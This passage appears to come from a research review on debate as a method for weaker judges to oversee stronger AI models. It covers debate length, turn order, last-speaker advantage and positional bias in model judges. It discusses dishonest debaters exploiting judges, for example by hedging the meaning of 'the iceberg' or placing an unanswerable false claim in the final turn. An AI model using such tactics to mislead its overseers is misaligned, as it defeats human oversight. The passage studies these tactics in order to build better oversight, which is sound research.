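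They measure how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth, not how accurate the judge is. Let p be the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the agent argues for it, and q the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the agent argues for that. Under their scoring rule, the measure equals 2(p − q). It is 0 if lying works as well as honesty, and 2 if the judge is always certain of the truth by the end.

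| Protocol | 2 turns | 4 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential debate | 1.387 | 1.366 |
| Simultaneous debate | 1.383 | 1.423 |
| Consultancy, consultant starts | 0.348 | 0.327 |
| Consultancy, judge starts | 0.367 | 0.283 |

Doubling the length lowered the score slightly in sequential debate and raised it slightly in simultaneous debate. Changing from sequential to simultaneous turns left the score almost unchanged in the short debates and raised it by 0.057 in the long ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant effect of either setting. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, q is 1 − p, so the scores directly give the judge's average probability for the true answer, which was about 84.6% in the short debates and 85.6% in the long ones.

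The judge had little room to improve, since its score without any help was 1.235, which corresponds to giving the true answer an average probability of about 81%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that in the original theory extra turns help on harder classes of problem, so they may have had no effect here because the questions were easy. They recommend repeating the test on harder mathematics. Their scores are also averages over five debater set-ups, which could hide a gain that occurred only with the strongest debaters.

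The length of these debates is also uncertain, because the results give it as two and four turns but the description of the set-up uses the same numbers for rounds. If the numbers refer to turns, the shorter simultaneous debate has no rebuttals and the comparison is close to that of Kenton and colleagues. If they refer to rounds, each side can reply even in the shorter debate.

The consultancy scores fell slightly in the longer sessions, whether the judge or the consultant spoke first. Khan and colleagues saw the opposite on QuALITY, a reading task, where a judge can ask questions to get more evidence from the consultant. A mathematics problem has no hidden text to ask about, so the judge may just hear more persuasion.

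### One critique, then rebuttals

The most recent of these experiments, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), separates the value of hearing an opponent from the value of continuing the exchange. One model, the proposer, solved a problem, and another, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution, without being assigned a side. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The experiment used 976 problems from programming contests and 120 from ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles about coloured grids. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic could not help just by quoting hidden text.

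The full format has two rounds of speeches. A shorter version stops after the proposer's solution and the critic's opening. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that type that are right with the share of cases of that type that the judge finds. This prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. If nine in ten solutions are correct, a judge who always approves is 90% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 47%.

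| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from full debate over consultancy | Judge checked the answer: consultancy | Judge checked the answer: full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
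| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, although the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. In all three, the critic's opening accounted for the whole gain. Adding rebuttals did not significantly change the scores, and the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. The agreement rate is the stronger evidence, because with at most 6% of verdicts changing, rebuttals could not have raised accuracy by more than six points even if every change had been an improvement.

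In the pairings where debate helped, the critic's main effect was to reduce the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10 points. The rate at which they rejected correct solutions stayed roughly flat. A critic of a program might supply an input on which the program fails, which the judge can then check. Elasky and colleagues also tried two independent consultants, with no critic, on two of the programming pairings, but debate still did better wherever it had beaten consultancy.

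They propose that a critic is useful only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge reading the solution alone. The judges also checked less when there was a critic, and summarised the critic's opinion instead. The last two columns of the table show this for correct verdicts.

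Rebuttals led the judges that did not benefit to check the answer more often, but the extra checking did not improve their scores. The gpt-oss judge checked the answer in 16% of the reviewed verdicts when it saw only the openings and in 31% when it also saw rebuttals. For Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 25% to 53%. Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions, and the failures could also reflect a general lack of ability in these judges, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

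### Why later rounds add so little

One explanation is that evidence matters more than argument, and debaters present most of their evidence at the start. Khan and colleagues tested the first part of this by giving judges debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer can lie more easily in its own words. Thirteen of the 16 human judges in their survey said they relied mostly on quotations. If judges decide this way, another round helps only when it adds new quotations.

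Language models often failed to bring in new text. In Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debates, 35% of the quoted material had appeared earlier in the debate, compared with 3% in human debates. The judges complained that it was hard to get the models to find anything new. Khan and colleagues saw the same habit in GPT-4-Turbo when they read the debates that human judges had got wrong. In 67% of those, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. They believe that better quotations for the right answer would limit the loss of accuracy in longer debates. These figures don't show whether repetition causes that loss. An experimenter could test this by having the quotation tool reject any passage the judge has already seen, then running the rounds again.

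Another possibility is that the debaters talk past each other. Michael and colleagues' judges rated how well each debater engaged with the opponent on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 1.6 and the human debaters 2.5. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates their human judges got wrong, the debater defending the correct answer had not properly responded to its opponent. Using 16 questions, they tested a prompt that encouraged more conflict between the debaters. But each experiment in that series used different questions, and accuracy in static debate ranged only from 86% to 92% across the series, so the results don't separate the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the questions.

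More engagement between debaters would not help a judge who ignores it. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged incorrectly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and the judge made a logical error in 11 of those. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the false argument, but the judge did not act on it. This matches the gpt-oss judge's tendency to summarise the critic.

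Weak judges may also lose track of a long exchange. Khan and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline to its inability to deliberate effectively as the rounds went on. There is less sign of this in people. Michael and colleagues tagged only 4% of wrong verdicts in human debates as cases where the debate was hard to follow, and Khan and colleagues 9%. Inattention was more common, at 38% and 25%, but a judge can overlook a clear argument in a short debate too. Kenton and colleagues told model judges to reason step by step before the verdict, which might help them keep track. This either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy, though they did not test it specifically on long debates.

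These explanations all concern debaters that have not been trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues think training might teach models to use later rounds to attack what the opponent has just said. However, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models.

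## Is it better to argue at the same time or in turn, and does the last speaker gain?

In a sequential debate, only the second speaker's last turn goes unanswered, which might give that speaker an advantage. Kenton and colleagues compared sequential with simultaneous debate and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. A year later, another group found that its judge favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of debaters. Both findings can be right, because a judge can favour the second speaker and still be just as accurate on average.

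### One extra reply

This table counts how many of the opponent's turns each debater can answer.

| Rounds | Simultaneous: either debater | Sequential: first speaker | Sequential: second speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

When debaters take turns instead of arguing simultaneously, the first speaker gets the same number of replies and the second speaker gets one more, because the second speaker can answer the first speaker's final turn. This extra reply is the only one in a one-round debate but one of 19 in a ten-round debate, so its value should shrink as debates get longer. But every sequential debate, whatever its length, ends with a turn that nobody answers.

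Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, describe both advantages. The second speaker gets an additional attack, and also a final word that the opponent can't refute and that may pull the judge towards the second speaker's side. (The same lead researchers ran the 2026 experiments in which people and models judged debates about science and technology.)

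Simultaneous turns remove both advantages, but debaters must then wait until the next round to reply to each other. Suppose debaters A and B argue about whether a bridge is safe. In round 1, A says that engineers tested it in spring, while B says that inspectors found a crack. In round 2, A says that a crew has repaired the crack, while B objects that the test covered only half of the bridge. A can't answer this objection until round 3, and if the debate ends there, B can't respond to the answer. In a sequential debate, B could have raised the objection in round 1 and A could have answered it in round 2, leaving B's second turn and all of round 3 to argue about the answer.

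A simultaneous debate of R rounds allows a chain of at most R turns that each answer the one before, while a sequential debate of R rounds allows 2R. Irving and colleagues' argument about holidays has four steps (Alaska, Bali, the late passport, the expedited passport), so it fits into two sequential rounds but needs four simultaneous ones, and the judge has to read eight turns instead of four. Simultaneous turns therefore allow less of the depth that the theory of debate relies on. This may not have mattered much in the experiments so far, since replies rarely made judges more accurate.

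### Do debaters engage more when they see the current turn?

The late replies could also make debaters argue past each other, since a debater may attack a point that its opponent is dropping at the same time. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) tested a related question in multi-agent discussion, where models exchange views without assigned sides. Three models discussed 20 world events over two rounds and forecast each event's effect on US inflation, with five runs per event. Under one protocol, each model saw only what the others had already written in the current round. Under another, it saw only the earlier round.

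Zargari Marandi measured the share of turns in which a model named another model and used one of the words "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support". The share was 3.8 percentage points higher when models saw the current round, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.069).

Part of the gap probably arises because the two protocols give models different numbers of chances to mention a peer. Three models debating for two rounds take six turns. If models see only the current round, the second and third speakers in each round have something to refer to, which makes four turns. If they see only the earlier round, nobody has anything to refer to in round 1, which leaves three. If models under both protocols mentioned a peer in 23% of the turns where they could, this difference alone would produce a gap of 3.8 percentage points.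 The experiment also differs from a sequential debate, in which debaters see the current round and all earlier ones.

Taking turns doesn't guarantee that human debaters engage with each other either. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the debaters took turns after their opening statements. In 21% of the debates that the judge got wrong (about five debates), the honest debater had failed to respond to the opponent.

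### Average accuracy and the second speaker's wins

Kenton and colleagues recognised that the extra reply might give the second speaker an advantage. They concluded that this possible advantage is unimportant because judge accuracy did not differ significantly between simultaneous and turn-based debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference on school mathematics either.

Kenton and colleagues ran this test with a single sample per turn, while their main experiments used the best of four. Best-of-N sampling could widen the gap between the speakers, because the second speaker could pick the candidate that best answers the first speaker's argument, while the first speaker would have to pick before the opponent had written anything.

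Carro and colleagues measured how often the second speaker wins debates on 145 questions that have no correct answer. Most are moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who needs to pass an exam, and some are contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated one another in all six pairings, with three turns each of up to about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

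Each pairing had 290 sequential debates, with each model opening once on each question. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them. Winning 163 or more, about 56%, would be significant at the 5% level. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more debates than chance would produce. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the second speaker still won more than half. o3 won 76% of the debates in that pairing, so there may have been fewer close verdicts for the order to change.

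A worked example shows how both results could hold for the same judge. Suppose the honest debater wins 65% of debates when speaking first and 85% when speaking second. If each order occurs equally often, judge accuracy is 75%. The second speaker wins the 85% of debates in which an honest second speaker succeeds, and also the 35% in which a dishonest second speaker beats an honest opponent, which averages to 60%. If h₁ and h₂ are the honest debater's win rates when speaking first and second, then:

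```
judge accuracy            = (h₁ + h₂) / 2
second speaker's win rate = 1/2 + (h₂ − h₁) / 2
```

Accuracy depends on the sum of the two rates, while the second speaker's advantage depends on the difference between them. Three hypothetical judges could therefore be equally accurate while treating the second speaker quite differently:

| Honest side wins when first | Honest side wins when second | Judge accuracy | Second speaker's win rate |
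|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 65% | 85% | 75% | 60% |
| 55% | 95% | 75% | 70% |

A test like Kenton and colleagues' would show no difference between these judges, but one like Carro and colleagues' easily would, since a 60% win rate means 174 wins in 290 debates.

The order still matters for individual questions. With the judge in the middle row, at least 20% of the questions get a different verdict when the honest side speaks second instead of first. An overseer who runs each question once, with the honest side always opening, would get 65% accuracy instead of 75%. Some formats fix the order, such as the critique format, where the critic always speaks after the solver. An advantage for the last speaker then does not cancel out across debates. Experimenters can reveal such an effect by reporting judge accuracy separately for debates in which the honest side spoke first and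 those in which it spoke second.

The gains and losses in the example also cancel exactly, but they may not in practice. Suppose that without a last word the honest side wins 75% of debates, or odds of 3 to 1, and that having the last word doubles a debater's odds. The honest side then wins 86% of the time when it speaks second (6 to 1) and 60% when it speaks first (1.5 to 1). Average accuracy is 73%, about two points lower than without the last word. That loss is smaller than the margin of error on Kenton and colleagues' tasks without a source article, so it would be hard to detect there. If having the last word helps an honest debater expose a lie more than it helps a dishonest one introduce a lie, average accuracy could rise instead.

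Other differences between the studies could matter too. A judge can sometimes check a mathematical answer directly but can't do this for a moral dilemma, so the last speaker's rhetoric may count for more there. Kenton and colleagues tested four judge models, which by default gave a verdict without reasoning first. Carro and colleagues used only one, which reasoned step by step before answering, so the advantage they found could be specific to that judge.

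### The first speaker chose its answer

Something other than speaking last could also explain Carro and colleagues' result. Before each sequential debate, the first speaker chose which answer to defend, and the second speaker had to take the other. The researchers gave the first speaker a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's own view. For example, they told a model that put duty above retribution that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Models often switched to the answer that suited the description, but the researchers never gave this persona to the judge model, which they instructed to be analytical and objective.

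First speakers therefore often argued against their own earlier view to please a fictional judge. If the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to share the debaters' original views, as models with similar training might, first speakers often defended the answer it found less convincing. Two other findings from the study support this. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they had previously believed. When a question came up repeatedly in sequential debates, an average of about 86% of the verdicts went to the same answer, even though the debaters changed.

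These conditions could make the second speaker's advantage statistically significant even if speaking order had no effect. Suppose the judge picks its favoured answer 86% of the time, regardless of who defends it or when they speak, and the first speaker chooses the other answer in 60% of debates. The second speaker then wins 0.6 × 86% + 0.4 × 14%, or 57% of debates. That is about 166 out of 290, three more than the significance threshold.

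Carro and colleagues argue that assignment can't explain the imbalance, since each model opens once and argues for both answers. But swapping the opener doesn't rule assignment out, because each opener still chooses its own answer after reading about the imaginary judge. They report that when two models chose opposite answers, each kept its answer in both debates. An experimenter could avoid this by assigning the answers at random, or by running all four combinations of answer and speaking order for every pair of models.

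The turn style also affected how the debaters ranked. Carro and colleagues computed Elo ratings that average over who opens:

| Debater | Elo, sequential | Elo, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 107.6 | 110.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −53.8 | −88.3 |
| GPT-4o | −59.8 | −35.3 |

The two strongest debaters kept their places and the two weakest swapped. By these ratings, GPT-4o should win about 49% of sequential debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash and about 58% of simultaneous ones. Experimenters who select debaters for persuasiveness may therefore choose different ones depending on the turn style. The differences may also be partly due to how the researchers assigned answers, because in simultaneous debates each model argued for both answers to every question.

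### Speaking last and being read last

Even with random assignment, it would be unclear why the second speaker won a sequential debate. The second speaker writes last and is also read last by the judge, so a win could come from a better reply or just from the order of the texts. Swapping the texts, as one can in a simultaneous debate, would put the reply before the argument it answers, so Carro and colleagues could only swap who opened and run the debate again.

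In the psychology of persuasion, primacy is an advantage for whatever people hear first, and recency is an advantage for whatever they hear last. A recency effect would favour the second speaker even if the last turn rebutted nothing. A primacy effect would work against the second speaker and could offset the value of the extra reply, so a balanced win rate would not rule out either effect. People may favour the last argument because they have partly forgotten the first. A language model has the whole transcript available when it reaches a verdict, so a preference for the last argument would need a different explanation, and effects found in people may not carry over to model judges.

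An experimenter could separate the advantage of being read last from the advantage of an extra reply by running simultaneous and sequential debates with the same debaters and judge. In simultaneous debates, neither debater can reply to the other's current turn, so any advantage for the argument the judge reads last must come from the reading order. Suppose the debater whose text comes last wins 54% of simultaneous debates and 60% of sequential ones. If the effects simply add up, four points of the ten-point advantage in sequential debates come from the reading order and six from the extra reply. Carro and colleagues had the judge read every simultaneous debate in both orders and have published their data, so an experimenter could calculate the win rate for simultaneous debates from their transcripts.

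### Turn rules in debates between people

Worries about turn order shaped human debate experiments before language models could debate well. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes experiments that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. People debated tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. At first they took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable.

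The researchers noticed that a dishonest debater could take control of the conversation. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had an uneven density, and the dishonest side pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Whichever debater set the framework for the problem also seemed to have an advantage. Debates went worse when the honest debater could only attack the other side's framework than when they made the constructive case. The researchers were also concerned about advantages for whoever moved first or last.

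As a precaution, they made the rules symmetrical. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, within a limit of 250 characters. They then simultaneously write objections to each other's arguments, under the same limit. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. Every argument thus receives an objection before the round ends, though neither side moves second. The debaters can't talk past each other for long, because the next round is about a single point they disagree on. Because the number of rounds is limited, the last objections still go unanswered, but this affects both sides equally.

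Simultaneous writing doesn't stop a debater from reinterpreting its own words later. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a debater who claims that an iceberg sinks lower when its trapped air escapes, that its displacement therefore increases, and that water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, or the ice together with its air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. The debater can say that the iceberg means only the ice if the opponent attacks the claim about displacement, and that it includes the air if the opponent attacks the claim about spilling.

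The team addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew which claim would be attacked. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater can quote this to the judge and attack the step from displacement to spilling. This is meant to stop debaters from gaining by waiting to see what the other side does. Irving and colleagues measured the same advantage when a liar did not have to name a false digit in advance. People can't be copied, so for human debaters the team proposed replaying the debate from an earlier point or having a teammate answer from the same information.

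Michael and colleagues had both debaters open at the same time and then take turns. The simultaneous openings made each debater build their own case, but B still had the extra reply and the last word in any debate that went beyond one round. The researchers assigned A and B to the answers at random, so this favoured neither the right nor the wrong answer on average. They also hid each round's speeches from the judge until both debaters had submitted theirs, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write.

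In these debates, B could not be sure of having the last word, because the judge could always ask for another round. Michael and colleagues recommend keeping this uncertainty in debates between AI systems, so that debaters always argue as if the opponent may reply. Suppose a false claim raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 70% if the debate stops there, but lowers it to 20% if the opponent can answer. The claim then helps the debater only if the chance of another round is below 40%. On the last turn of a fixed-length debate that chance is zero, so the false claim always helps.

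The calculation assumes that the chance of another round doesn't depend on what the debater writes, but a judge convinced by a false claim is more likely to end the debate. Michael and colleagues propose that judges wait one more round after changing their minds, which would give the opponent a chance to answer such a claim.

### When the speakers also decide

In multi-agent discussion, the first speaker can have the advantage. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model answer multiple-choice questions as a group. The three models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, each reading everything said before its turn, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The researchers tested ten combinations of weaker and stronger models on about 800 questions from four benchmarks. They varied only whether the stronger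 model spoke before or after the two weaker ones.

| | Stronger model speaks last | Stronger model speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Group adopts the stronger model's answer | 58.83% | 79.84% |
| Accuracy of the group's answer | 66.43% | 68.78% |

The top row covers only the questions, about 45% of the total, where the stronger and weaker models gave different answers on their own and the group adopted one of the two. Moving the stronger model to first place therefore switched the group to that model's answer on roughly nine questions in every hundred, but accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. On most of these nine questions, the switch must have made no difference to accuracy or its gains and losses must have cancelled out. As in the example with 65% and 85%, the order affected whose answer the group adopted much more than how often the adopted answer was right.

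Xu and colleagues compare this with human teams, in which a junior member who speaks first can anchor a discussion so firmly that senior colleagues never fully overcome the effect. The models in their groups could change their answers and also voted, so an early answer could influence the vote by persuading other members before they had written anything. Debaters with assigned answers can't persuade each other in this way. Carro and colleagues, for instance, told theirs never to concede or abandon their position. Only the judge can be persuaded, and the judge reads every turn before deciding.

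Xu and colleagues found that making a model more stubborn weakened anchoring, as expected if anchoring works through a willingness to agree. With the stronger model still speaking last, instructions to be less agreeable raised the share of disagreements it won by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. Instructions to be more agreeable lowered them by 11.1 and 5.1 points.

Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that found the opposite order effect. Zhang's team took viewpoints that models had written independently and changed only the order in which the models read them before updating their answers. Later viewpoints had more influence. Speaking first may therefore help because it shapes what the others write, while being read last may help when the arguments stay the same.

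The two effects could occur together when expert models deliberate freely before a weaker judge decides, as in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. The first expert to speak could pull the others towards its answer, and the judge could then give extra weight to whoever spoke last. If a panel of judges discusses a debate before voting, the first judge to speak could also anchor the rest, even if the debaters wrote at the same time.

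## How should the order shown to the judge be balanced?

A judge can favour one side of a debate because of order alone. One debater may have written first, had its text read first by the judge, or had its answer labelled A. These often coincide, and an experimenter who wants to balance them needs to know which can still be changed after the debate.

### Writing first, being read first and being called A

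Writing first matters only in a sequential debate, where the second speaker may gain from having the last word. The order in which the judge reads the speeches and the labels given to the debaters can matter in both sequential and simultaneous debates.

After a simultaneous debate, the experimenter can swap the debaters' texts and letters and have the judge read the transcript again. This works only if the debaters haven't mentioned the letters or each other's names, so Khan and colleagues left both out of the prompts. They also showed each debater a transcript with its own arguments first, whichever letter it had. In interactive debates, human judges often addressed a debater by name or letter, so the researchers had to run each one twice, once in each arrangement.

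After a sequential debate, the experimenter can still change which letter labels each side, but reversing the order of the texts requires a new debate in which the other side opens, as in the experiments of Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025).

| What may favour a side | Simultaneous debate | Sequential debate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing first | does not arise | run a new debate |
| Being read first | swap the texts | run a new debate |
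| Having the letter A | swap the letters | swapping the letters leaves the texts in the same order |

In Khan and colleagues' transcripts, Debater A always argued for answer A and always came first, so their swap reversed the letters and the reading order together. This cancels both effects on average, but it can't show which of them the judge responds to. To find out, an experimenter would need four versions of each transcript. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time overall, being read first is worth 6 points, and having the letter A is worth 4:

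| | Correct answer has the letter A | Correct answer has the letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer read first | 90% | 82% |
| Correct answer read second | 78% | 70% |

The usual swap compares only the 90% and the 70%.

### What a fixed order does to accuracy

If a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 70% when it comes second, its balanced accuracy is 80% and its positional bias is 10 points, half the gap. If the experimenter always put the correct answer first, this judge would score 90%, and a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%.

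Comparing protocols doesn't cancel out the error, because the bias can differ between them. Suppose that without debate, the same judge has a balanced accuracy of 76% and a positional bias of only 2 points. With the correct answer always first, the experimenter would report 90% with debate and 78% without, a gain of 12 points when the real gain is 4.

Experimenters can measure positional bias without knowing the correct answers by showing the judge every debate in both orders and counting how often it picks the first answer. An unbiased judge would do so 50% of the time. If a judge picks the first answer in 90% of the debates where that answer is correct and in 30% of those where it is wrong, it picks the first answer 60% of the time overall, a bias of 10 points.

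### The judges of 2024

Khan and colleagues compared the positional bias of several judges on 47 questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias under every protocol, and they suspect that less capable models resort to guessing. GPT-4-Turbo's bias was similar to that of the human judges, who showed very little when they read debates. The human judges were notably more biased when they saw only the question and the two answers, so position may matter most when a judge has little other information. The sample was so small that a single question is worth about two percentage points of accuracy.

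The researchers expected GPT-4-Turbo to be around 50% confident in verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the answers. Its average confidence was lower in these cases, but in a quarter of them it was still more than 98% confident, so discarding low-confidence verdicts would miss many of the reversals. GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, might have given better calibrated probabilities, but its bias was so strong that it always chose answer A.

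### Why a second order made no difference to Kenton and colleagues

Khan and colleagues recommend judging every debate in both orders. When Kenton and colleagues tried this, they found no significant change in mean accuracy and slightly less variance. They concluded that it is enough to randomise which answer comes first. However, their judges often had a positional bias, which was greater in debates than under the other protocols.

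In Khan and colleagues' single-order runs, the correct answer always came first, as they told Kenton and colleagues privately. For the judge in the example, adding the other order would lower the reported accuracy from 90% to 80%. Kenton and colleagues instead randomised the order in their single-order runs, so the same judge would already score about 80%, and adding the other order would change this only by chance. Their result supports randomising, but it doesn't show that judges are unbiased.

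Khan and colleagues showed the judge the same debate again with the sides swapped. They ran the judge at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so almost any change of verdict must come from the swap. Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate for the reverse order, so a verdict could also change because the arguments were different. To measure the effect of order on individual questions this way, they would also have had to rerun debates in the original order and count how many verdicts changed.

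### One random order or two readings?

Suppose the judge in the example reads 128 debates, the number of questions in each of Kenton and colleagues' tasks. It is right in both orders on 70% of them, right only when the correct answer comes first on 20%, and wrong in both orders on 10%. The 95% margins of error are then roughly:

| | One random order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts needed | 128 | 256 |
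| Accuracy | 80% ± 6.9 points | 80% ± 5.7 points |
| Gap between the two orders | 20 ± 13.4 points | 20 ± 6.9 points |

The second reading improves the estimate of accuracy only a little, because it adds no new questions. Collecting the 256 verdicts from 256 different debates would reduce the margin to 4.9 points. But new debates take more compute to produce. Khan and colleagues generated 48 candidate arguments for each turn of a best-of-16 debate, or 288 for six turns, so one more verdict by a model adds very little compute. With human judges, reading time is a large part of the expense, and the second reading needs a different judge because the first will remember the debate.

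Randomising by coin toss can also leave one order more common than the other. With 128 questions, the correct answer could come first in 75 of them instead of 64, which would raise the example judge's expected accuracy by 1.7 points. Experimenters can avoid this by randomly assigning exactly half of the questions to each order. If they record the order, they can report accuracy separately for each, which reveals a large bias even if the judge reads each debate in only one order.

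Only judging each debate in both orders shows which verdicts depend on order. If the judge is 90% accurate in one order and 70% accurate in the other, its verdict changes in at least 20% of debates, and in as many as 40% if it never gets the same debate wrong in both orders. An overseer can send the debates whose verdicts change to another judge instead of accepting the first verdict.

Balancing the order removes the advantage of one position, but a biased judge still makes more mistakes. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies statistical models that rank language models from the verdicts of several judges and estimate each judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its preferences respond to a difference in quality. Let D be the share of equally good pairs in which a judge picks the first response, minus the share in which it picks the second. If the statistical model doesn't account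 for position, the estimated sensitivity is about 1 − D² times its true value when the responses are close in quality, even if every pair appears in both orders. For a judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, D is 0.8, so the estimate is about 36% of the true value.

Suppose that without positional bias this judge would favour the correct answer in a debate by odds of 4 to 1, and so be right 80% of the time. Its bias multiplies the odds of whichever answer comes first by 9.

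| Correct answer | Odds in its favour | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Comes first | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Comes second | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Average of both orders | | 64% |

Much of the loss comes from the judge's bias, so an experimenter who sees only the 64% might mistakenly conclude that the debates were weak. If the judge reports probabilities, the experimenter can recover the original odds by multiplying the odds from the two orders and taking the square root, which gives 4 to 1 again. This assumes that position changes the odds by the same factor in both orders. The method helps little if the bias overwhelms everything else. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' data, the judge DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of its verdicts on pairs that it saw in both orders.

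In a sequential debate, the experimenter has to randomise who opens or run the debate in both orders. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) describes a test of both orders, in which models with opposing starting positions debated whether a text was relevant to a search query. Reversing the order left 654 of 676 labels unchanged. Eight of the others changed from relevant to irrelevant and 14 changed the other way, a split that could easily arise by chance. But the comparison covered only cases in which the models reached consensus, which were probably easier than most.

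### Judges released since 2024

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, they presented each pair in both orders and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. These are ten of the results:

| Judge | Released | Positional bias (points) |
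|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 19.2 |

Some judges now have almost no positional bias on this task, so the 2024 figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo don't predict their bias well. But newer models aren't always less biased. GPT-5.4 has nearly twice the bias of GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every comparison produced a winner, Qwen 3 8B's bias would produce a 38-point gap between the two orders.

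Norman and colleagues also counted how often a verdict changed when they swapped the order of the responses. Earlier studies had found rates of 25% to 50%. Across the 16 judges in this part of the test, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38% on the harder set, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on it. The researchers had switched off the reasoning that some models normally do before answering, so the rates might differ with it on.

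Asking a judge the same question again doesn't reveal position bias. When Qwen 3 8B judged the same pairs repeatedly, its verdicts were almost perfectly consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, because it favoured the same position every time.

None of these tasks was a debate. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes positional bias as strongest when the two responses are close in quality. Two copies of the same model often write arguments of similar quality, which might explain why Kenton and colleagues saw more bias in debates than elsewhere.

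A judge's bias toward one position can change direction between tasks. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in both orders. It chose the same position both times in 795 cases, and that position was the second in 794 of them. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, in 273 of 300 such cases. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. That test was much smaller, but *DIAL* (2026) also cites evidence that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Experimenters therefore need to measure the bias on their own debates.

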